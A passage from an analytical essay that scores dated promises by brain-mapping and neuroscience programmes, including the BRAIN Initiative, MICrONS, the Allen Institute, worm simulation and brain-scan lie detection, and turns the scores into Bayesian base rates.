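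The plan is far more precise about controlling neurons. Researchers can give neurons light-sensitive proteins and switch chosen cells on or off with a laser, which lets them test whether a pattern of activity causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. NIH expected experimenters to control 100 neurons independently in year 6, 1,000 in year 7 and 10,000 in year 8, while collecting other data from the same animal. NIH called a million an "ambitious goal".

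By the end of year 8, in September 2023, experimenters had controlled hundreds of neurons, and no published experiment appears to have come near 10,000 since. The working group had warned that laser power would quickly limit large experiments. This target counts as missed, although the only evidence is that nobody has published a success. The target matters because many causal tests of a theory about neurons require this kind of control.

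The plan's promises of explanation are much looser. By the end of year 5, researchers were to develop "a detailed understanding" of the mechanisms behind different forms of learning and construct "a mechanistic understanding of how motor acts are initiated, controlled, sequenced and terminated". Neither milestone specifies an animal, a behaviour or a test. Someone who knows the research on how flies learn to avoid a smell could therefore say the learning milestone was met, at least for one form of learning, while a reader who wants to know how a person learns to play the piano would say it was missed.

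NIH expected the most important outcome to be "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function". Fair-minded readers would agree that nobody has one, but they could disagree about when it was due. The plan covered ten years, but the working group also wrote of great leaps forward "in just a few years or decades". All three promises are therefore too vague to score. A harsher scorer who treated the end of the relevant phase as the deadline would mark all three as missed.

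### The Human Connectome Project and its 1,200 volunteers

Researchers in the Human Connectome Project scanned living people with MRI and never set out to make a wiring diagram of individual neurons, though the word "connectome" suggests one. One type of MRI scan follows the movement of water, which travels more easily along bundles of nerve fibres than across them, so it shows the routes of the main bundles. Another tracks blood oxygen while a person lies still. When oxygen levels in two regions rise and fall together, researchers infer that the regions work together, though they may have no direct connection.

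The smallest unit in such a scan is a cube one or two millimetres wide, which can hold tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Mapping mammalian synaptic connectivity* suggests that "projectome" would have been a better name, because the scans show only large-scale pathways.

The larger of two research groups funded by NIH planned to map the brains of 1,200 healthy young adults in five years and look for links with their behaviour and lifestyle, according to *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology*. It collected data from 1,206 people between 2012 and 2015 and published the final dataset in 2017. Of those people, 1,113 had usable scans of brain structure, and 889 had a complete set of the main scan types. Other scientists have used the data heavily, and in 2016 members of the project used them to divide each half of the human cortex into 180 areas.

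Under the scoring rules this promise is partly met, because the target was 1,200 mapped brains and the group mapped at most 1,113. That seems harsh for a shortfall of 7 per cent. A scorer who counted everyone who took part would record the promise as met late. Either way, the project came much closer to its target than any attempt to simulate a brain did, partly because MRI scanners already existed. The group had to improve them and recruit volunteers, but it knew from the start that people could be scanned.

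### MICrONS and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

MICrONS, the US intelligence agencies' programme, began in 2016 with a five-year schedule. Researchers were to map the connections in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, then reverse-engineer its circuits and use what they learned to improve machine learning.

Francis Crick used almost the same example in 1979. He thought that the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain would always be out of reach, and wrote that "It is no use asking for the impossible" (Zimmer, 2025). The MICrONS result is therefore also evidence against his pessimistic forecast.

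A team showed video clips to an awake mouse and recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute then cut the same piece of tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed each one with electron microscopes. A group at Princeton used machine learning to trace the cells from slice to slice. Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* gives the totals as more than 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses and four kilometres of axons, the branches that carry signals to other cells. The data fill 1.6 petabytes. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, told Princeton University (2025) that it was unusual to get "both the structure and the function together" in one experiment.

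The team put the reconstruction online in 2021 and published the main papers in Nature in April 2025. A computer made most of the map. If it loses an axon between two slices, a synapse ends up attached to a fragment, and nobody knows which neuron sent the signal. People have to find and repair these breaks by hand, and they had done so for only a small subset of the neurons when the papers appeared. Zanichelli and colleagues call proofreading a bottleneck, particularly for the large and complicated neurons of mammals.

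The promise to map the connectome therefore counts as partly met. The whole volume has been imaged and automatically reconstructed, but for most pairs of neurons, an outsider cannot reliably tell whether they connect. A more generous scorer would accept the automatic reconstruction and count the promise as met on time. The task Crick called impossible is not quite finished either, because the recordings are slow and leave out many of the cells.

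### What became of the MICrONS algorithm goal

The second half of the programme produced much less. The team compared the map with the recordings and found that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect, even when they are in different visual areas. This finding is useful, but it falls far short of describing the calculation that the tissue performs. Team members also trained an artificial network that predicts well how the mouse's neurons would respond to new videos. But the network is itself opaque, so researchers who want an explanation now have to interpret it as well as the cortex.

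The promise to reverse-engineer the circuits counts as missed. Unlike the NIH milestones, it concerned a particular piece of tissue and had a five-year schedule, which leaves less room to argue about what success would mean. Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring what neurons do from their wiring an unsolved problem. Recordings often cannot show how a circuit works because many different models fit the same activity, and the wiring map lacks most of the chemical details that determine the strength of a connection.

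The count excludes the goal of better machine learning, as it does the Human Brain Project's brain-like computers, because neither is a measurement, a simulation or an explanation. MICrONS had at least one modest success with this goal. In 2019 members of the programme reported that an image classifier coped better with noisy pictures if they trained it partly to imitate activity recorded from mouse visual cortex. However, developers of the leading AI systems have not adopted an algorithm taken from the MICrONS map, and the advances behind large language models came from elsewhere. Most of the benefit has gone from machine learning to brain mapping, because machine learning made it affordable to trace the neurons.

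### Atlases, flies, marmosets and programmes still running

The Allen Institute for Brain Science began in 2003 with a plan to map the mammalian brain at the level of cells. Its staff sliced mouse brains and stained them to show where each of about 20,000 genes was active. They finished the mouse atlas in 2006, and thousands of papers have since cited the institute's atlases. The description of the mouse atlas at its launch gave no deadline, so the atlas cannot be included in the count. Leaving it out probably makes the record of measurement promises look worse than it should. The institute later took on the harder task of explaining how mice see.

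The connectome of an adult fruit fly, which 287 researchers completed in 2024, is outside the count for a similar reason. It grew out of several projects and had no single dated promise. It covers about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and correcting the automatic tracing took roughly 33 person-years of proofreading. In the 1980s, the only complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

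The next animal is a vertebrate, the zebrafish. *Fish Fire&Wire*, from Janelia Research Campus, describes a wiring diagram of a young zebrafish whose brain activity the same team had recorded, but Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that proofreading of zebrafish brains was still under way. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute said in 2025, in a CNN report carried by KVIA, that he hoped to be able to say in three or four years that mapping one was possible. He said the human brain was about 1,500 times the size of a mouse's, and his colleague Clay Reid called a map of all its connections "something for the distant future".

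Japan's Brain/MINDS concentrated on the marmoset, a small monkey. Its researchers have published maps of gene activity and of connections from the front of the marmoset's cortex. The programme's mission, to study the networks behind higher brain functions and gain "new insights" into information processing and disease, is too vague to score. The China Brain Project is still running and cannot yet be scored on its main aims, which include explaining the neural basis of cognition.

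### Did measurement promises do better than explanation promises?

The last column of the table gives an alternative score where a reasonable person could defend one. A dash means no other score seems defensible.

| Programme and source | Promise | Type | Deadline | Score | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main count** | | | | | |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Census of cell types, starting with mice | Measurement | September 2020 | Met late | – |
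| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Cheaper and sharper mapping | Measurement | September 2020 | Too vague to score | Met on time |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Independent control of 10,000 neurons | Measurement | September 2023 | Missed | – |
| Human Connectome Project, 2010 plan | Maps of 1,200 adult brains | Measurement | 2015 | Partly met | Met late |
| MICrONS, 2016 plan | Connectome of a cubic millimetre of cortex | Measurement | 2021 | Partly met | Met on time |
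| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Mechanisms of learning | Explanation | September 2020 | Too vague to score | Missed |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Mechanisms of motor acts | Explanation | September 2020 | Too vague to score | Missed |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Comprehensive understanding of mental function | Explanation | Unclear; perhaps September 2025 | Too vague to score | Missed |
| MICrONS, 2016 plan | Reverse-engineering the circuits | Explanation | 2021 | Missed | – |
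| Brain/MINDS, mission statement | New insights into information processing | Explanation | 2024 | Too vague to score | – |
| **Talks and articles** | | | | | |
| Brain Activity Map, 2013 article | Hundreds of thousands of neurons recorded at once | Measurement | March 2023 | Met on time | Partly met |
| **Not yet due** | | | | | |
| Brain Activity Map, 2013 article | A million neurons, less invasively | Measurement | March 2028 | – | – |
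| China Brain Project | Neural basis of cognition | Explanation | 2030 | – | – |

A series of rising targets for the same thing counts as one promise, scored on the latest definite target that has fallen due. The instruments for controlling neurons count as measurement because researchers use them to collect data. *BRAIN 2025* has many more milestones than the six in the table, so scoring them all could change the overall result.

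The main scores only weakly support the common belief. Of the four measurement promises that can be scored, one was met late, two were partly met and one was missed. The only explanation promise that can be scored was also missed. Even if the type of promise made no difference, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the explanation promise was one of the two missed out of five.

The alternative scores make the contrast much sharper. Four of the five measurement promises would have been met by 2026, two of them on time, and all four of the explanation promises that received a score would have been missed. A split this lopsided would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time (5/126). However, almost every change in the last column of the main count favours the common belief, and three of the four explanation promises come from the same plan, so they are not independent. Most of the failures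 in the sharper contrast are also promises that were not written clearly enough to test.

The measurement promises are much more precise than the explanation promises. In the main count, one of the five measurement promises is too vague to score, compared with four of the five explanation promises. In a single article, Alivisatos and colleagues likewise gave years and numbers for the neurons they expected to record, but no date for understanding what the circuits do. How well somebody understands learning can't be counted the way neurons, volunteers and cubic millimetres can.

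## Scoring the promises to explain a nervous system and identify mental states

A few promises to explain a nervous system or identify mental states are precise enough to check. A researcher at MIT gave dates and odds for simulating a worm, a neuroscientist bet a case of wine on finding a neural signature of consciousness, and companies sold brain scans they said could detect lies. These promises resemble the interpretability claims more closely than a cell census does, because keeping them meant saying what a set of neurons was doing. But they came from individuals and small companies, so they do not meet the inclusion rules and serve only as supporting cases. The Allen Institute's ten-year plan for the mouse cortex meets the rules and is included in the main count.

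### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a diagram of their connections since 1986, when computers could already simulate that many neurons. Decades later, nobody has fully explained how the worm's nervous system works, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough.

In 2011 two people announced on the forum LessWrong that they were working on simulating a worm's nervous system. Stephen Larson coordinated OpenWorm, a volunteer project. David Dalrymple, at MIT, thought OpenWorm relied too much on the anatomy of dead worms. He planned to give living worms light-sensitive proteins, disturb single neurons thousands of times and record how the others responded. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 review, reproduces his forecasts. He expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was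 still open in 2020. When another user asked for odds, he gave a 76 per cent chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by January 2020.

Nobody had one by either date. The first miss is unremarkable, since well-calibrated forecasts made at 76 per cent confidence are wrong about one time in four, but those made at 99.8 per cent should be wrong only once in 500. Dalrymple knew that he was prone to "ridiculously near-future dates", but this did not make him much less confident. Another commenter, who put the chance of failure by 2015 at 90 per cent, was right, and based the forecast on the wild optimism of doctoral students in their first year or two rather than on any knowledge of worms.

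Dalrymple left the project in 2012. He later wrote that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel it when he did, and he blamed the field's slow progress on a lack of funding and researchers. That explanation is plausible for his own project, since $1 million is a tiny fraction of the brain programmes' budgets, but it is weaker for the whole field, because several established laboratories have studied the worm's nervous system for decades. Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem is still open and that a lack of data has kept OpenWorm from making substantial progress towards a truly scientific simulation in ten years.

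### Why the wiring diagram was not enough

Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. It shows that one neuron contacts another, but not how strong the connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Even ten connections of unknown sign allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) different circuits, and the worm has thousands of connections. *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) reports that the makers of one simulation seem to have set every connection to +1 or −1 without measuring any of them.

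The strengths of the connections also change. A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food and then seek out that temperature. It does this without growing new neurons or connections, so it must be adjusting the ones it has. A simulation with fixed strengths cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm.

Neurons can also influence cells they do not touch, by releasing small molecules that drift through the tissue. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton published an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had planned. The researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 10,000 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because of this signalling outside synapses.

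The 2014 post also proposed a test for a successful simulation. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, then scan and simulate both groups. If the simulated worms differed as the real ones did, the scans would have captured what the worms learned. Nobody has passed this test, which is similar to a hidden-goal audit of an AI model.

### Worm and fly simulations in 2025 and 2026

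The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at modelling a whole brain from its molecules, wires and neurons. Some specialists evidently think the serious work has yet to start, forty years after the worm's wiring diagram.

Forecasters are now much more cautious than Dalrymple was. As of September 2025, 115 people on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) gave a 30 per cent chance that someone will upload a worm to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists before 2030. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system*, requires at least 90 per cent accuracy across everything the worm does. Its 14 forecasters expect such a model in 2050, 39 years after Dalrymple expected to need two or three years.

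Researchers have done better with the fruit fly, although its brain has several hundred times as many neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the whole fly brain in Nature. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total crossed a threshold. The researchers set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They then activated or silenced neurons in living flies, and the predictions mostly held.

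The model by Shiu and colleagues explains part of a behaviour, much as tracing a language model's computation can explain how it answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It covers feeding and some grooming but leaves out learning and signalling outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues had not promised this result by a date, so it does not count in the scoring, but it is evidence against the view that wiring diagrams explain nothing.

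In 2026 researchers at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd model by connecting a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly's body, with a trained network translating the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The trained network can produce most of the movement in such a model, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that the simulated brain is right.

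### The Allen Institute's plan for mouse vision

In March 2012 the Allen Institute announced a ten-year plan, with $300 million from Paul Allen for the first four years. *Exploring cortex in a high-throughput manner by building brain observatories* (Koch, 2014), by the institute's chief scientist, described the plan as an initiative "to understand the structure and function of the neocortex", the brain's outer layer, in mice and humans. Staff would exhaustively describe its cell types and their connections, and build "brain observatories" to record neurons in living mice. They concentrated on vision, where neuroscientists had an established theory to test.

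The theory goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who moved bars of light in front of cats in the late 1950s and listened to single neurons. Many neurons fired only for a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. In the simplest mathematical version, the neuron's response *r* is

*r* = max(0, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …),

where each *s* is the brightness at one point and each *w* is a weight, positive where light excites the neuron and negative where light suppresses it. Other neurons respond to the angle wherever the bar falls within a wider area, and the model handles them by squaring filtered signals like this sum. The formula is almost the same as the one for a single unit in an artificial neural network.

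*Leveraging the Allen Brain Observatories* (De Vries, 2024) describes how the institute tested this model. De Vries's team imaged more than 63,000 neurons in six visual areas, over 1,300 hours, in more than 250 awake mice. The mice saw moving stripes, flashing spots, 119 photographs shown 50 times each, and clips from the Orson Welles film *Touch of Evil*. The team fitted the model to part of each neuron's data and used it to predict the rest.

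About 10 per cent of the neurons responded reliably to all four main kinds of image. For these, the correlation between the predicted and actual responses was typically about 0.4, which counts as good in this field but means that the model accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation (0.4² = 0.16). For most of the other neurons, the correlation was close to zero. When the Allen Institute published the survey in December 2019, Koch said in its *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds* that neuroscientists had believed in simple principles that were "in all the textbooks".

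The model may not be the only reason the predictions were poor. About a third of the neurons did not respond reliably to anything on the screen, and no model can predict a response that comes and goes at random. Those neurons may respond to something the mice never saw. Mice also see less sharply than the cats and monkeys in the original experiments. De Vries accepts Hubel and Wiesel's account of the neurons they found, but thinks such neurons are a small minority in the mouse. Earlier researchers had found so many partly because they searched with bars of light and stopped at cells that fired strongly. Anthropic's researchers had a similar experience with neurons in language models.

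The project did well as a survey. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) counts 104 papers and preprints that reused its two main data sets by the end of 2022. It also describes how hard it can be to tell what the instruments recorded. An electrode picks up many cells at once, and software has to work out which signals came from the same neuron. When other researchers ran six such programs on one recording, more than 1,000 apparent neurons showed up in only one program's results, and just 73 showed up in at least five. Simulations suggested that many of the disputed neurons were false detections.

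The institute's modellers have continued to build simulations. *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) assembles 230,000 simulated neurons from measurements and published estimates. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of about 67,000 neurons, within limits set by the biological data, on a single graphics chip in around ten hours. Training supplies values that nobody has measured, but these may differ from the values in the mouse's brain.

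Research on narrower questions has been more successful. Cosmic Log's *Scientists study the brain cells that show us illusions* reports on work by the institute and the University of California, Berkeley, on neurons that help fill in the missing edges of a shape in an illusion. When the researchers used lasers to activate these cells in mice that were not looking at the illusion, the visual cortex produced activity like that evoked by the illusion, which is causal evidence about one step in vision.

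In March 2025, in the podcast episode *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, Koch told the host Sean Carroll that the institute's current work included catalogues of cell types, studies of development and connectomes, and that "by and large, we don't think too much about consciousness". In the Allen Institute's podcast *Why don't we understand the brain*, De Vries gives one reason why explanation lags behind. People know how a heart produces a heartbeat, she says, but she would not know how to define a thought, let alone measure one.

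The plan gets two scores because it makes two types of promise. The promise of a survey was partly met. The institute built the observatories and had sorted the cells of the mouse cortex into types by 2021, but nobody has exhaustively described the connections. The promise to understand the neocortex counts as missed. The plan set no test for it but did set a ten-year schedule, and the institute's own scientists say they do not understand how most of the neurons they recorded work. A scorer who read "initiative to understand" as naming a research topic would call this promise too vague.

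### A case of wine for a signature of consciousness

In June 1998, in a bar in Bremen, Koch had already bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that within 25 years someone would discover a "specific signature of consciousness" in the brain. That wording comes from New Scientist (2018). Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes the bet as being on a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness, and Nature's *Decades-long bet on consciousness ends* (2023) describes it as being on the mechanism by which neurons produce consciousness.

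A signature and a mechanism are different targets. A doctor can measure a fever, which is a signature of infection, without knowing how infections work. If researchers had found a reliable signature but no mechanism, Koch and Chalmers might have argued about who had won their bet. Chalmers had not claimed that the search was hopeless, and Koch told Carroll that Chalmers only thought it would take much longer.

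Koch and Chalmers judged their own bet, and on 23 June 2023, at a conference in New York, they agreed that the search was still going on and that Chalmers had won. "I conceded publicly on stage," Koch said in WYSO's *A 25 year-old bet on human consciousness gets settled* (2023), and he handed over six bottles of wine. The concession is good evidence because Koch had reasons to resist it, including his support for one of the two theories whose test helped to settle the bet. In *Consciousness*, Murphy quotes John Horgan on a second bet, for another case of wine, to be settled in 2048.

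### Testing two theories of consciousness against each other

The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the Templeton World Charity Foundation started a series of these collaborations to narrow down the many competing theories.

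Integrated information theory, which Koch supports, identifies consciousness with the power of a system's parts, taken as a whole, to affect one another. Its supporters expected the relevant activity to be towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. This theory's supporters expected the front of the brain to play a central part.

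The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiment and published the results in Nature in April 2025. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for between half a second and one and a half seconds. They recorded brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors around the head, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients for medical reasons. The length of each display mattered because the theories disagree about what happens while a picture stays in view.

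| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture does | Found in some areas |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Not found |
| Global workspace | The front of the brain carries what the person sees | Found for the kind of object, but not for its orientation |
| Global workspace | A second burst of activity occurs at the front when the picture disappears | Mostly not found |

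The results challenged parts of both theories. Supporters of both replied that the recordings may have missed the signals they expected, which is a fair objection because the electrodes sample only small parts of the brain. Koch joked to Carroll that people who have worked on a theory for 20 years don't simply say "my theory is wrong". Still, the experiment required the theories' supporters to commit to results that would count against them, which is rare in this field.

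Doctors can sometimes detect consciousness without an agreed theory of it. Koch described a device that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the electrical response. Scores are high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, with a threshold of about 0.31 between the two groups. Koch says the device correctly identifies 95 per cent of unconscious people (its specificity), but he helped to found the company developing it, so he has an interest in that figure. The method has to be calibrated on people who can report whether they were conscious, and none of them is trying to distort the result.

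### From brain activity to a mental state

Suppose a scan shows activity in a brain area that is often active when people lie. Concluding that this person is lying is a reverse inference, meaning one that reasons backwards from brain activity to a mental state. It can fail because the same area may be active for many other reasons.

The psychologist Russell Poldrack put numbers on the problem in 2006, using Broca's area, a region long associated with language. He looked it up in a database of published brain-imaging comparisons. The region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 that did not, or 8.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, about 2.3. It measures how much more probable the activity is if language is involved than if it is not, and it enters the calculation like this:

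odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio.

Someone who started with even odds that language was involved would end with odds of 2.3 to 1, or a probability of about 69 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent would end at only 20 per cent. Activity in one of the brain's best-known language areas is therefore modest evidence that a person is using language.

Modern decoders do better because they use patterns across thousands of points in the brain and learn from labelled examples. Researchers still need to know how often the pattern occurs when the mental state is absent, which they can count in an experiment but often cannot in ordinary life.

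### Brain-scan lie detection

Two American companies turned reverse inference into a product. No Lie MRI began offering scans in 2006, and Cephos followed soon after. No Lie MRI advertised accuracy above 90 per cent and estimated that this would rise to 99 per cent once it had finished developing the product, but it didn't say when that would be.

The 90 per cent figure had some basis. In a 2005 experiment, Andrew Kozel and colleagues asked volunteers to take either a ring or a watch from a drawer and then deny taking anything while in the scanner. The researchers developed a method on one group and tested it on 31 new people. For 28 of them, it correctly identified the object they had taken. But everyone in the experiment had taken something and lied about it, so the result could not show how often the method would wrongly identify an innocent person as lying.

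A later experiment by Kozel and colleagues did include innocent people, since only some of the volunteers carried out a mock sabotage. The method correctly identified all nine saboteurs tested, but it also flagged ten of the 15 innocent volunteers. The likelihood ratio for a positive result was therefore only 1.5 (100 per cent divided by 67 per cent). If a fifth of suspects were guilty, a positive scan would raise the probability of guilt from 20 to 27 per cent.

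People can also deliberately defeat the scan. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues asked volunteers to hide that they recognised their own date of birth among other dates, and the scan identified every liar. The researchers then spent a few minutes teaching the volunteers to move a finger or toe, too slightly to be seen, when certain other dates appeared. This made those dates meaningful too, and accuracy fell to 33 per cent.

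The courts considered Cephos's method in the case of Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist accused of defrauding government health insurers. Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, scanned Semrau twice, and one of the scans indicated deception. Laken attributed this to fatigue and repeated the test with different questions, and the new scan indicated that Semrau was truthful. Laken offered to testify that Semrau had told the truth, but conceded that the scan could not show whether he had answered any particular question truthfully.

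In 2010 a magistrate judge recommended excluding the evidence. He accepted that researchers had tested and published the method, but found that nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory and that scientists did not generally accept it for real cases. Semrau was also older than the volunteers in the studies and had far more at stake. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2012, and no American court appears to have accepted such evidence over an objection since.

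### The scores

| Who and when | Promise | Type | Deadline | Who judged | Score | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main count** | | | | | | |
| Allen Institute, 2012 plan | Survey of cortical cells, connections and activity | Measurement | March 2022 | Outside users of the data | Partly met | Met on time |
| Allen Institute, 2012 plan | Understanding the neocortex | Explanation | March 2022 | Its own scientists | Missed | Too vague to score |
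| **Supporting cases** | | | | | | |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Complete simulation of the worm's nervous system | Simulation | January 2020 | No appointed judge | Missed | – |
| Koch, 1998 | A neural signature of consciousness | Explanation | June 2023 | Koch and Chalmers | Missed | – |
| No Lie MRI, 2000s | Lie detection with 99 per cent accuracy | – | None given | No appointed judge | Not scored | – |
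| **Not yet due** | | | | | | |
| Koch, 2023 | The renewed bet | Explanation | 2048 | – | – | – |

With the Allen plan, the main count includes two promises of explanation that have a definite score, and both are misses. Dalrymple's and Koch's failed forecasts deserve less weight than their fame suggests, because nobody listed individual neuroscientists' forecasts before the outcomes were known.

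## Turning the scores into a base rate

The scoring so far covers 20 promises that have fallen due, 15 of them in the main count. Only eight of those 15 were precise enough to get a definite score, so any rate from them is rough. We can still work out how rough it is and which scoring decisions matter most.

### Every promise in one table

The last column repeats the alternative scores that a reasonable person could defend.

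| Programme and source | Promise | Type | Due | Outcome | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main count** | | | | | |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 proposal | Integrated research platforms | Measurement | September 2023 | Met on time | Partly met |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Census of cell types, starting with mice | Measurement | September 2020 | Met late | – |
| Human Connectome Project, 2010 plan | Maps of 1,200 adult brains | Measurement | 2015 | Partly met | Met late |
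| MICrONS, 2016 plan | Connectome of a cubic millimetre of cortex | Measurement | 2021 | Partly met | Met on time |
| Allen Institute, 2012 plan | Survey of the cortex | Measurement | March 2022 | Partly met | Met on time |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Independent control of 10,000 neurons | Measurement | September 2023 | Missed | – |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Cheaper and sharper mapping | Measurement | September 2020 | Too vague | Met on time |
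| Human Brain Project, 2012 proposal | Simulations from mouse to human brain | Simulation | September 2023 | Too vague | Met or missed |
| MICrONS, 2016 plan | Reverse-engineering the circuits | Explanation | 2021 | Missed | – |
| Allen Institute, 2012 plan | Understanding the neocortex | Explanation | March 2022 | Missed | Too vague |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Mechanisms of learning | Explanation | September 2020 | Too vague | Missed |
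| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Mechanisms of motor acts | Explanation | September 2020 | Too vague | Missed |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2014 plan | Understanding of mental function | Explanation | Perhaps September 2025 | Too vague | Missed |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 proposal | Community effort towards a new understanding | Explanation | September 2023 | Too vague | – |
| Brain/MINDS, mission statement | New insights into information processing | Explanation | 2024 | Too vague | – |
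| **Talks and articles** | | | | | |
| Brain Activity Map, 2013 article | Hundreds of thousands of neurons recorded at once | Measurement | March 2023 | Met on time | Partly met |
| Blue Brain, 2009 talk | A detailed model of the human brain | Simulation | July 2019 | Missed | – |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 article | A complete simulated human brain | Simulation | End of 2023 | Missed | – |
| **Individual forecasts** | | | | | |
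| Dalrymple, 2011 | Simulation of the worm's nervous system | Simulation | January 2020 | Missed | – |
| Koch, 1998 | A neural signature of consciousness | Explanation | June 2023 | Missed | – |

In the main count, researchers kept one of the six scorable measurement promises on time and another late. They kept neither of the two scorable explanation promises. The promise kept on time was from the Human Brain Project, the programme people most often cite as a failure.

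### From a count to a probability

Two explanation promises are too few to estimate a base rate by dividing the number of promises kept, *k*, by the number scored, *n*. Neither was kept, so the estimate would be 0 out of 2, or zero, which would mean that nobody will ever keep one.

The usual textbook interval works badly for samples this small. It adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the observed share, so for 0 out of 2 the margin is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0 per cent. For 1 out of 6 it runs from −13 to 46 per cent. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the method also does badly in easier cases. For 12 tosses of a fair coin, the textbook 95 per cent interval contains the true value only about 85 per cent of the time.

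For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives, and the one used here starts from a prior. A prior states how plausible each possible rate is before anyone looks at the data. The Jeffreys prior gives a rate *p* the density

1 / (π√(*p*(1 − *p*))),

which is high near 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle. It puts a 20 per cent chance on the true rate being below 10 per cent and another 20 per cent on its being above 90 per cent. That suits a type of promise that may turn out to be almost always feasible or almost never. In the calculation, the prior acts like half a kept promise and half a broken one, so the average estimate after seeing the data is

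(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

One promise kept out of six gives an estimated rate of 1.5/7, or 21 per cent. Given this prior, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 56 per cent.

| Type, main count | Scored | Too vague | Kept on time | Estimate and interval | Kept by December 2026 | Estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 6 | 1 | 1 | 21% (2–56%) | 2 | 36% (8–71%) |
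| Simulation | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Explanation | 2 | 5 | 0 | 17% (0–67%) | 0 | 17% (0–67%) |
| All types | 8 | 7 | 1 | 17% (1–45%) | 2 | 28% (6–59%) |

The simulation row has no estimate because no simulation promise in a funding document was clear enough to score. With no data, the formula returns 50 per cent, which is the average of the prior and is not evidence about brains. The talks and articles supply two misses, which would give 17 per cent. Adding Dalrymple's worm forecast, also a miss, would make the record 0 out of 3 and the estimate 13 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 54 per cent.

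The 17 per cent for explanation promises is also mostly prior. It is what anyone would get after two failures at anything.

### Promises that are not independent

Promises from the same programme share managers, money and methods, and tend to succeed or fail together, but these intervals treat each promise as independent. Only the BRAIN Initiative has two scorable measurement promises, and counting each programme once raises the observed measurement rate from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, and the estimated rate from 21 to 25 per cent.

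Links between programmes matter more. IARPA's programme summary, *MICrONS* (2022), lists the Allen Institute as one of three main contractors. Both missed explanation promises therefore involved the same institute, and both teams worked largely on the visual cortex of mice. If the two count as one case, the record is 0 kept out of 1, the estimate rises to 25 per cent and the interval widens to between 0 and 85 per cent. The two missed simulation promises from talks and articles are even closer to being one case, since Markram made both and both were about the human brain.

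Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If any two promises in a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

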